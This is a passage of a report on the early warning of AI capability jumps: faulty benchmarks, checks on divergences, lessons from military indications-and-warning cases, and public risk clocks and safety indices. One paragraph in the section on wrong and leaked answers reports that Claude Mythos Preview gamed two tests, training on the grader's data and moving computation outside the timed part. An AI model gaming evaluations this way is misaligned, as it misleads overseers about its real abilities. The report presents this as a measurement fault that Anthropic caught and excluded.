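For tasks with many steps, tracking accuracy per step can give much earlier warning than tracking final answers. A model that needs 30 correct steps gets half its answers right when its accuracy per step reaches 97.7%. If the error rate per step halves each year, an alarm set at 90% accuracy per step would sound about two years before that point. For multiple-choice questions, the probability the model gives the correct answer is worth recording, but it may not give earlier warning, as on MMLU. Fine-tuning is therefore the better check for these questions.

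If a model's weights are public, its success at a dangerous skill after fine-tuning is itself a warning, because anyone with the right data could fine-tune it the same way.

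## Divergences produced by faulty measurement

Indicators can also diverge because a measurement is faulty or has changed, while AI itself stays on its usual course. On a chart, such a false divergence can look exactly like a real one.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR introduced its current suite of time-horizon tasks in January 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the suite has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. But the longest task takes 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. METR (2026) acknowledged that the latest models already failed relatively few tasks in the suite.

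Estimates for the best models are very uncertain because there are too few hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. The central estimates imply a doubling time of two months, but the interval is consistent with anything from almost no growth to a doubling every three weeks.

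METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. A statistical consultant's essay, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, fitted earlier models' horizons to their AECI scores almost perfectly and predicted 40.3 hours for Mythos. Plotting 16 hours against the AECI would have made capability appear to rise faster than the time horizon, but only because METR didn't have long enough tasks to measure a longer horizon. The essay also predicted a horizon of 5.5 hours at 80% success, which METR's tasks could still test.

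Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements in November 2026 and warned that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and modelled METR's own capability index, the MCI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

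The new tasks raise the ceiling but can also cause false divergences. If METR estimates how long a task would take a person instead of timing someone, an error in the estimate changes the measured horizon. Open-ended work also needs human graders, whose standards may change. Some such drawback is hard to avoid. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that new reasoning tests must give up at least one of four familiar features: using only text, being short, being easy to grade, and being something human experts do better than AI.

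Safety tests saturate too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that recent models passed the thresholds on all but one of its automated research tests. Those tests could once show that a model was too weak to speed up research much, but an alarm tied to them would now sound for almost every new model.

### Scales that shift or stretch

The AECI shares one of the ECI's fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130. Anthropic released two models with that name and, when it first published the AECI, mistakenly assigned the score to the newer one. It corrected the error in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

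An invented example shows how such a mistake distorts a scale with two fixed points. Suppose the newer Sonnet should score 133 but is set at 130, while GPT-5 stays at 150. The gap between them grows from 17 points to 20, and every other gap on the scale also grows by 18%. Growth of 14 points a year would become 16.5, and a model that should score 174 would get 178, which would falsely trigger an alarm set at 175.

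The slope ratio would not change, because the earlier and later slopes stretch equally. Anthropic's mistake therefore couldn't have produced the upward bend in the AECI. But anyone who took one model's score from the Mythos card and another's from the Opus 4.7 card would have been comparing scores on different scales.

A scale can also be uneven without anyone making a mistake. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer's models improved at a constant rate, their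 time horizons would rise quickly through the easy range and then more slowly. The time horizon would diverge twice from a steadily rising capability index, even though the pace of progress hadn't changed.

### The same model under different settings

Anthropic reported that the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on the science test GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes such differences to evaluation settings, but developers often don't publish their prompts or their temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, the gap between 55% and 65% corresponds to about 5 ECI points, or four and a half months of recent progress. An analyst who switched from one source to the other could mistake this gap for a jump in capability.

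Strict marking can also lower a score. Three small models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would score 25%, because they didn't put their answers in the required format.

The software around a model may affect its test scores as much as the model does. In one of Anthropic's tests, models rewrite a program to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard tools and 427-fold with experimental ones. Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold with the standard tools, so the experimental tools helped Opus 4.6 slightly more than an upgrade to Mythos Preview would have. Anthropic also found that its tests had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, and had to retest Opus 4.6.

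The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that OpenAI could run only 477 of SWE-bench's 500 coding problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 70% of those could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on the full set. On the same benchmark, the 40-billion-parameter model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors, but its test environment was apparently misconfigured. An efficiency alarm flags small models with very high scores, so a fault like this could easily trigger one.

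### Wrong answers and leaked answers

Epoch AI used AI to help review its FrontierMath benchmark and found errors in about 42% of the problems. It released a corrected version in June 2026. Scores rose, but the models' rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Tech Jack Solutions warns that scores from the two versions are hard to compare.

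A benchmark can rank models correctly even when many of its answers are wrong. In the worst case, all of the faulty problems, 42% of the total, mark correct solutions as wrong. A model that can solve 80% of the sound problems then scores 46%, and one that can solve 60% scores 35%. Fixing the faulty problems raises these scores to 80% and 60%, so the order stays the same but both models appear to improve suddenly. The errors also produce a false plateau, because even a perfect model could score only 58%.

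Contamination occurs when a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured its effect by writing more than 1,000 new problems to match the school mathematics test GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although many of the leading models did about as well on both. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of it.

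A model can also cheat during the test in ways that fresh questions wouldn't prevent. In a forecasting test, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on it. In another test, which timed a training program, Mythos Preview moved the relevant computation outside the timed part. Anthropic caught both tricks when it checked the transcripts and excluded those runs from the scores.

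### Compute, revenue and dates

The input measures on the other side of a divergence also have faults. Outsiders often have to estimate training compute, as they did for GPT-5. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR received separate compute figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, which outsiders don't have.

Revenue figures depend on the period they cover. Developers often quote annualised revenue, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If monthly revenue grows tenfold in a year, the annualised figure is 2.3 times what the company received over the previous twelve months. A chart that switches from received to annualised revenue would then show revenue more than doubling, although customers paid no more. A similar change of definition helped turn one of Azhar's bubble gauges red.

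Public release dates leave out the time when only the developer has a model. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The old AECI trend rose 1.6 points every six weeks. If the early version was as capable as the announced one, dating the model from its first internal use would raise its lead over the trend from 5.8 points to 7.4. A constant delay matters little because it shifts every model's date by the same amount. But if a developer starts to hold its models back for longer, public progress will seem to slow while its internal models get further ahead of its released ones.

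Measurements can arrive late too. METR says it may take some time to test a new model and may skip some releases, so a flat stretch in the time horizon may mean only that METR hasn't tested the latest models.

Comparing different models can greatly exaggerate a gap. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark-based time horizons and OpenAI's internal ones when comparing the same models. The gap was 133-fold when Naam instead used an estimate for the best model available on 1 September. The choice of models probably explains at least part of that fourfold difference.

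### Checking a divergence before acting on it

Five checks can catch most of these faults. The list below starts with those that need only existing data and ends with the slowest. The delays are rough estimates.

| Check | What it can rule out | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the index without each family of benchmarks | A fault in one group of related tests | Hours to days |
| Repeat the analysis using only the data available at each past release | An alarm that depends on hindsight or sounds for every new model | Days, if someone saved the old data |
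| Compare independent measurers | One organisation's mistakes or choices | Weeks to months |
| Run old and new models under the same settings | Changes in prompts, tools, budgets or grading | Days to weeks |
| Wait for the next model | A lucky result or a one-off jump | Two to three months |

Anthropic tried the first check on the AECI and found the slope ratio relatively stable, though it said the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and methods. It calculated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This is a weaker test than removing whole families, because only about one random sample in 3,000 would leave out all the benchmarks in a family of five.

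If the alarm stops when one family of tests is left out, the analyst still has to find out whether the jump was a measurement fault or a real but narrow advance. Leaving out every cybersecurity test, for example, would have hidden Mythos Preview's real jump in hacking ability. Reading some of the model's answers may show which explanation is right.

The second check refits the index as of each past release date to see whether every new model looked like a break in the trend when it appeared. Anthropic described running this check on the AECI but gave no results. The share of ordinary past releases that would have triggered the alarm gives a rough false alarm rate. If six of the last ten ordinary releases would have triggered it, another alarm is only weak evidence of a real break.

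Comparing different people's measurements reveals an error only if they don't share its source. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An alarm based on the growth of time horizons is therefore less vulnerable to this error than one based on their length. An error of that size could reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to about 14, but couldn't account for all of it. However, ErnestScribbler and Fithian both used METR's tasks, so neither would have found a fault in the tasks. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

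Fixed settings make the comparison fair but can hide real progress, because an old set of tools may limit a new model that could do far more with better ones. The analyst can run both models twice, once with identical settings and once with the best settings known for each. If the new model leads only in the second comparison, the gain may be real but depend on the tools.

Waiting for the next model is the slowest check, and the result can mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 made Mythos Preview look like a one-off jump, but later models showed that it wasn't. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier time horizon grows by about 60% in a two-and-a-half-month wait. If the alarm is about AI speeding up its own development, the next model is also a product of that faster research.

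Every check can also lead a developer to dismiss a real change. If a real change has a 90% chance of passing each of the five checks and the results are independent, it will pass all five only 59% of the time. A developer can reduce the risk from checking by running the first four checks at the same time and taking easily reversible precautions, such as restricting access to the model, before the results are in.

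## Conflicting indicators in military warning

Military intelligence services have often explained away warnings that turned out to be real. In their usual practice, called indications and warning, analysts use peacetime to list the steps an adversary would probably take before attacking, such as calling up reservists, moving ammunition forward or sending civilians home, and then check incoming reports against the list. They call each step an indicator, and evidence that the adversary is taking it an indication. The classic account, Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise*, draws on her decades as a warning analyst for the US government.

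### Why counting misleads

Grabo warns against simply counting the steps on the list that analysts have seen, because a few preparations that make sense only before a war can outweigh dozens that also happen in peacetime. The steps also overlap. One large exercise moves troops, fuel and headquarters, so it can add several steps to the count.

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999), the CIA analyst Richards Heuer argues that evidence matters only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another, a property he calls diagnosticity. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but barely helps a doctor identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause it. In Heuer's method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which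 may not be the one with the most evidence for it.

Probability theory gives the same idea a formula:

odds of war after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if war is coming) / P(evidence if it is not)

Suppose the chance of war starts at 10%. Observing ten independent preparations, each 1.1 times as likely before a war as before an exercise, raises it to 22%. Observing a single preparation that is ten times as likely before a war raises it from 10% to 53%, although a simple count of indicators would score this one point and the ten weaker preparations ten.

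Missing indicators need explaining too. Suppose reservists are called up before 90% of wars and 10% of exercises. If analysts would detect 90% of call-ups, detecting none cuts the odds of war rather than an exercise almost fivefold. If they would detect only 30%, it cuts those odds by a quarter. A count of indicators scores a missing step as zero whether the adversary hasn't taken it, nobody could have seen it, or the adversary thinks it unnecessary.

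The National Academies record the objection that Heuer's method ignores how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. Bayes' formula takes this into account, but a strong prior belief can outweigh good evidence. An analyst who started at 1% instead of 10% would put the chance of war at only 9% after seeing a preparation that is ten times as likely if war is coming.

### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, after massing their armies in plain view. Israel's Military Intelligence had explained the Egyptian preparations as an exercise. It assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and on 4 October it reported that the chances of war were low. A similar Egyptian build-up in May had not led to war, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*.

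American analysts also failed to predict the attack. According to Penney's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, they did consider that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, might start a war he expected to lose militarily.

On the night of 4 October the Soviet Union hurriedly evacuated its experts and their families from Egypt and Syria. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* describes reports of the departures reaching an emergency meeting in the defence minister's office the next morning. A military exercise would not have explained why Moscow was evacuating families. A quarrel with Egypt might have, since Egypt had expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers the year before, but Moscow was much less likely to have quarrelled with both Egypt and Syria on the same night.

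A single score based on troop movements would probably have been high in both May and October. A threshold low enough to trigger an alarm in October would therefore have given a false alarm in May, and false alarms make officials discount the next warning. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* calls this the cry-wolf syndrome. The contradiction created by the evacuation was far better at telling the two build-ups apart, but it appeared later than a high troop score would have, little more than a day before the attack. Israel's plans assumed about 48 hours' notice to mobilise its reserves.

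The evacuation was also most useful when combined with other evidence. An Egyptian source had just warned Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war was imminent, and news of the Soviet departures made that warning more credible. This supports requiring a second trigger when there is time to wait for one.

After the war, Israel changed its system to keep disagreements visible. According to the Cairo Review (2023), Mossad and the foreign ministry were to build their own analysis units, Military Intelligence would set up a function to challenge accepted assessments, and prime ministers would see raw reports as well as finished ones.

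### The Soviet RYAN model

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack by the United States. The KGB, the Soviet security service, looked for signs of one under a programme called RYAN, an abbreviation of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* dates the KGB's joint work with East German intelligence on RYAN to 1981–89. A KGB catalogue from 1984–85 listed 292 indicators.

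RYAN also included a computer model that closely resembled a composite warning index. The main public account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret US report partly declassified in 2015. It says the model went into use in 1979 and drew on 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered the data, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, reportedly received monthly results.

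The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from a US first strike |
| 45 | The reading by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the model's score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report also contains a claim, whose source is redacted, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. However, the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and could not tell how much it influenced Soviet leaders. The board suspected that the leaders liked the numbers because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

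The model's worst flaw was using a measure of Soviet weakness as a warning of American attack. If US power grew 3% a year faster than Soviet power, a score of 45 would fall to 40 in about four years, even if nobody in Washington was planning an attack. The score also didn't show why it had changed. A drop from 50 to 45 could mean that Soviet power had shrunk by a tenth or that American power had grown by a ninth, and neither would be evidence that an attack was coming.

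Signs of real preparations, such as dispersing bombers or evacuating officials, could have contradicted the score. The KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for such signs, but some officers felt that the requirements were badly designed because of rushed deadlines. Historians also disagree about how much of RYAN ever worked. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks in August 1984 about a newly developed detection system, nine months after the NATO exercise Able Archer 83, which many people consider the most dangerous moment of the scare.

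The Americans kept no such score, but they handled contradictions badly. Two US intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not genuinely fear an imminent conflict, and dismissed statements to the contrary as propaganda. But the Soviet navy had greatly shortened the time its missile submarines needed to prepare for launch, and Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert during Able Archer. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board faulted the analysts for explaining such facts away. It also found that double agents had revealed changes in what Warsaw Pact spies were looking for, but nobody had linked this to the national list of key warning indicators, so it had no weight there, much as hacking ability had almost none in the general ECI.

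The board proposed giving each explanation two weights, one for its probability and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts in 1984 thought there was a 90% chance that the Soviet statements were propaganda and 10% that the fear was real. If wrongly dismissing a real fear would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly dismissing propaganda, the less likely explanation should get more than twice the weight in deciding what to do. The best response to an alarm may be restraint. The board thought the officers running Able Archer were right to do nothing when parts of the Soviet forces went on alert, although the officers had acted on instinct and without guidance.

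### Europe before the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 followed almost a year of visible preparations. *Blinded by Bias* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025) lists ten NATO governments that had thought a full-scale invasion likely, including those of the United States, Britain and the Baltic states, and twelve that had thought it unlikely, including those of France, Germany and Italy. The classification is based mainly on the governments' public statements. Germany's vice-chancellor at the time said that the country's foreign intelligence service had reported the build-up as an exercise.

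One reason for doubt was that some indicators lagged behind the troop numbers. *When Russia Went to War* (Muzyka, 2022) compares Russia's preparations with a list of indicators that Muzyka published in 2020 for an attack on NATO. Before March 2021 Russia had 20 to 25 battalion tactical groups (combat units of several hundred soldiers) near Ukraine. By the end of January 2022 it had four or five times as many, but personnel for some of the equipment were only starting to arrive. Supply and medical units moved towards the border in mid-February. Russia offered no political justification for an attack until 21 February.

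On a list with equal numbers of military and political indicators, only about half would therefore have been present in mid-February. Anyone who waited for the political indicators would have had at most three days' warning. A score for military preparations alone would have given a better warning, since Muzyka judged that all of those indicators were "flashing red" by mid-February.

Other evidence seemed to directly contradict warnings of an invasion. The Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), a reconstruction based on more than 100 interviews, reports that Poland's foreign intelligence service had good insight into Belarus, where Russia had stationed the forces that could advance on Kyiv from the north. The service saw mostly new recruits who lacked ammunition, fuel and training, and thought they were a distraction from a limited attack in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. It was less alarmed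 than Poland's prime minister, whose government Sweijs and colleagues place among the ten, sounded in public. Other Europeans calculated that Russia's army would be far too small if even a tenth of Ukrainians resisted. John Keiger quotes an interview from soon after the invasion in which France's chief of defence staff said French intelligence services had thought conquering Ukraine would be too great an undertaking.

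Heuer's table shows how careful analysts could reach different answers. In this simplified version, + means the evidence fits the hypothesis and − means it doesn't.

| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Attack on the Donbas only | Full invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops massed near Ukraine | + | + | + | + |
| Units stayed after exercises ended | − | + | + | + |
| Medical supplies sent to the troops | − | − | + | + |
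| Unfit troops on the northern route to Kyiv | + | + | + | − |
| Plans for a new government in Kyiv | − | − | − | + |

The first row doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, because massed troops fit all of them. War on the Rocks reports that the next two rows worried British and American officials. Without the last row, only the hypothesis of an attack on the Donbas has no evidence against it, and that was roughly Poland's conclusion. The Americans had detailed evidence of Russia's plans for Ukraine's political future. They shared much of it, but often hid where it came from to protect their sources. Officials who remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 were reluctant to accept it without knowing its origin.

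With the last row included, a limited attack and a full invasion have one minus each, so the analyst can't choose between them by counting and has to explain the contradictions. Russia could send unfit troops into a full invasion if it expected little resistance, and a Western service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight. Plans for a new government in Kyiv are much harder to reconcile with an attack limited to the Donbas.

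Evidence that Russia's force was too small and badly prepared misled European services about whether Russia would invade, but it was a good guide to how the invasion would go. The force failed to take Kyiv, while Washington and London, which had predicted the invasion, wrongly expected a quick Russian victory. Averaging the indicators would have mixed evidence about whether Russia would attack with evidence about whether it would succeed. But the case also counts against relying on contradictions between indicators, because several services noticed a real one and were falsely reassured by it.

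### Hindsight and the missing record

These cases look clearer now than they did at the time. Heuer describes an experiment in which people estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they tended to remember giving the events that occurred higher probabilities than they had. People who investigate an intelligence failure also tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Muzyka wrote in July 2022 that the invasion had been predictable in hindsight, but in November 2021 he had called it "a real possibility", which was a better warning than most but much less certain.

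Hindsight also affects which cases people study. Historians have examined the Soviet evacuation of 1973 closely because a war followed. Few people write about the odd departures, unexplained alerts and missing supplies that weren't followed by war. Suppose five military build-ups in 100 lead to war, and a striking contradiction appears in four of those five and in 19 of the 95 that end peacefully. A historian who studied only the wars would find the contradiction in 80% of them, but an analyst who saw it during a new build-up should put the chance of war at about 17%, because only four of the 23 build-ups where it appears lead to war.

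Some cases would be hard to classify even with a full record. In spring 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine, President Biden telephoned President Putin and offered a summit, and Russia announced that its exercises were over. At the time, diplomacy seemed to have worked. An analyst could also count the episode as a false alarm or, as Muzyka does, as the first phase of preparations for the invasion. How the episode is classified changes the false alarm rate of any warning rule tested on that period.

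### How far the comparison with AI goes

At least one writer on AI policy has argued for applying military warning methods to AI benchmarks. The writer contends that signs of danger are scattered among groups that don't pool them, as naval and diplomatic signals were before the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. The writer also argues that assessments should rest on what AI systems can do, because their intentions are too ambiguous to judge.

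The comparison between military warning and AI warning has limits, because AI progress comes from many developers with no common plan or date, rather than from a single adversary with a plan to conceal. An army needs fuel, ammunition and medical supplies before it can invade, so analysts can list the steps in advance. Nobody has a comparable list for a dangerous jump in AI capability. Contradictions between indicators also tend to have different causes. Russia announced troop withdrawals in early 2022 while adding forces elsewhere, but an odd benchmark score is more likely to come from a faulty test than from an attempt to hide an attack.

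Heuer's test can be used wherever there are competing explanations. If a model's scores jump, the cause could be better algorithms or a larger training run. Another high score on a similar benchmark fits both explanations, but a much higher running cost is more likely with a larger model, so it helps to separate them. AI analysts are also better placed than intelligence services to build the missing record of how often a divergence meant nothing, because they can rerun old models, while nobody can rerun a military build-up like that of May 1973.

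## Public risk clocks and indices tied to regulation

Intelligence analysts can explain conflicting evidence to a few officials and answer their questions. A warning for the public has to be much shorter, and the shortest is a single number. A number is easy to remember, fits in a headline, and can be compared with last year's. But it doesn't show which danger has grown, how sure the experts are, or what to do. If the number also triggers legal duties, the companies it measures have a reason to manipulate it.

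### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine that nuclear scientists founded in 1945, has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Midnight stands for a global catastrophe caused by technology. The first setting was seven minutes to midnight. According to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the artist Martyl Langsdorf chose it because it looked right on the page.

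The later settings are also judgements. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained that the magazine's editor set the time until 1973, when a board of experts took over. The board asks whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years, rather than feeding data into a formula. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), which reprints a 2021 interview, Bronson acknowledged the drawback that the board asks its experts to "set aside all nuance".

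On 27 January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists AI as one of several reasons, along with nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and the rise of autocracy. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* describes the board's concerns about AI in more detail, including its use in nuclear command and control and the risk that it could spread disinformation or help design new pathogens. Neither document attributes a specific share of the move to AI. Because the clock combines all these dangers, it might not move if the danger from AI doubled while the nuclear danger fell.

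Compensation of this kind has probably happened before. In January 2016, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists welcomed the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and the Paris climate accord, but left its clock at three minutes to midnight (*It is still three minutes to midnight*). The accompanying press release (Sinclaire, 2016) quoted the board's view that these were "only small bright spots" in a darker world. The unchanged time showed neither the progress nor the reasons for discounting it.

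The clock is also too slow to work as an alarm. It stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the board left the clock alone because it had already taken the rising tension into account. The board moved the clock forward eleven months later, in January 2023, largely because of the war.

Another problem is that the clock has little room left to move toward midnight. When it stood at three minutes, Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* asked whether the board would eventually have to move it in seconds. The board has done so since 2020. The size of a step now means very little. In 2025 the board moved the clock by one second and said that even a move that small should be taken as a sign of extreme danger. A person interviewed in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight* worried that the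 measure loses its power this close to midnight.

### IMD's AI Safety Clock

IMD, a Swiss business school, launched a similar clock for AI, the *AI Safety Clock*, in September 2024. Midnight is the point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of mental work and acts without human oversight) becomes dangerous to humanity. The clock's three dimensions are sophistication (how well AI reasons), autonomy (how far it works without people) and execution (how much it can affect the physical world). A dashboard tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts combine the results with their own judgement. IMD doesn't publish weights or a formula.

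The table gives the readings that IMD (2025) and IMD (2026) report, with the clock's average speed since the previous reading.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Minutes moved per month | Some of IMD's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | – | Better language models, early AI agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | 1.0 | More capable agents, ties to defence |
| February 2025 | 24 | 1.0 | Cheap open models, deregulation |
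| September 2025 | 20 | 0.6 | Wide business use of agents, AI weapons |
| March 2026 | 18 | 0.3 | Agents in everyday software, military AI |

IMD called the September 2025 move the biggest yet, but it also covered the longest interval. In minutes per month, the clock has slowed to a third of its original speed. A slope-ratio test would therefore show danger growing more slowly, even though the period includes the months after October 2025, when METR thinks Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed. The clock still stood at 18 minutes in early September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

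The clock measures risk and not only capability, so this doesn't prove it wrong. IMD also counts regulation, which can move the clock back. A reading of 18 minutes could therefore describe very capable AI under strict laws or weaker AI under none, and a minister would need to respond differently to each. IMD justifies combining many assessments by arguing that independent judgements improve accuracy, but its news feeds may not be independent, because hundreds of them may repeat the same company announcement.

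### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than estimating the danger to the world. The institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It sorted 37 indicators into six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best, from A to F. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

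Anthropic came first with 2.66 points out of a possible 4.3, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's average doesn't show its D+ for existential safety, the grade that matters most to people worried about extreme risks. A zero there would have lowered the average to about 2.4, which is still a C+.

Small changes in the letter grades deserve little attention. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but it missed the C+ boundary of 2.3 by only 0.02. The panel had gained a member and the index two indicators since the previous edition, so the fall may have nothing to do with OpenAI's conduct. xAI fell from D to F in the first edition for which it didn't return the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety practices from poor disclosure.

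### Whether public numbers change anything

The evidence that risk clocks change opinion or policy is thin. Discover's *The Doomsday Clock’s Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* describes a study that found a correlation between the Doomsday Clock's settings and people's health. Wars and economic crises could affect both, and the study didn't measure opinions about risk. *Apocalypse now or later* (Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori, 2024) found that Italians' fear of nuclear war followed news coverage during the first six months of the war in Ukraine. A widely reported clock could plausibly affect people briefly too, but the study didn't test one. DT Next's *Mobilising fear* argues that constant warnings of apocalypse may dull people's sense of risk, which is plausible, but the article doesn't test it.

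The AI Safety Index has not prevented companies from weakening their promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. The companies might have retreated further without the index. Meta published a more detailed safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth, but legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, so the index may not have prompted the change.

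Grades can change policy when a powerful body issues them. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in *Politics by Number* (2015) that countries were more likely to outlaw human trafficking once the US government started to monitor and grade them. The US government could also impose sanctions for bad grades, a power that no publisher of an AI clock has. People also have more reason to manipulate a ranking when it is influential. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021, after investigators found irregularities in the data for several countries, including China.

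The US government's colour-coded terrorism alert is a clearer failure. It had five levels, from green to red, and ran from 2002 to 2011. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle one, so people learned nothing from seeing yellow again. When it rose to orange, they learned that the danger had grown, but usually not where, from whom or what to do about it. The alert was more useful when officials added details, as in August 2004, when they raised the level for financial institutions in New York, New Jersey and Washington.

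In *Color Bind* (2007), Jacob Shapiro and Dara Kay Cohen argued that an alert that gives no reasons can persuade people to take burdensome precautions only if they trust the government issuing it. There was some reason for suspicion, since Robb Willer found in 2004 that President Bush's approval rating rose by nearly three points on average after a terror warning. The system that replaced the color-coded alerts describes the specific threat, recommends precautions and gives each alert an expiry date.

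### Explaining a divergence to a minister

A divergence is harder to put on a poster than a clock, but many can be explained in one sentence. These examples use findings from earlier sections:

- "This model is about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, but only a month or two ahead overall."
- "Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it."
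- "AI has become much more capable since last winter, but the best safety grade is still a C+."

Each sentence identifies what moved and what did not, which also suggests whom to call. The first is a matter for the cybersecurity agency. By contrast, a minister who doesn't know the scale can't interpret "the index has risen from 166 to 174".

This works for two or three named indicators. But if a T² test raises an alarm because five indicators no longer move together, an honest summary is "several measures that usually agree have stopped agreeing". The minister will ask which ones and why, so the analyst needs to find the source of the alarm before the meeting.

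A short sentence can also be very misleading, like the one comparing the cost of a single DeepSeek training run with American companies' entire budgets. A second sentence should therefore give the most likely innocent explanation and the date by which someone will check it.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually put it, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

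| Form | How it works | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
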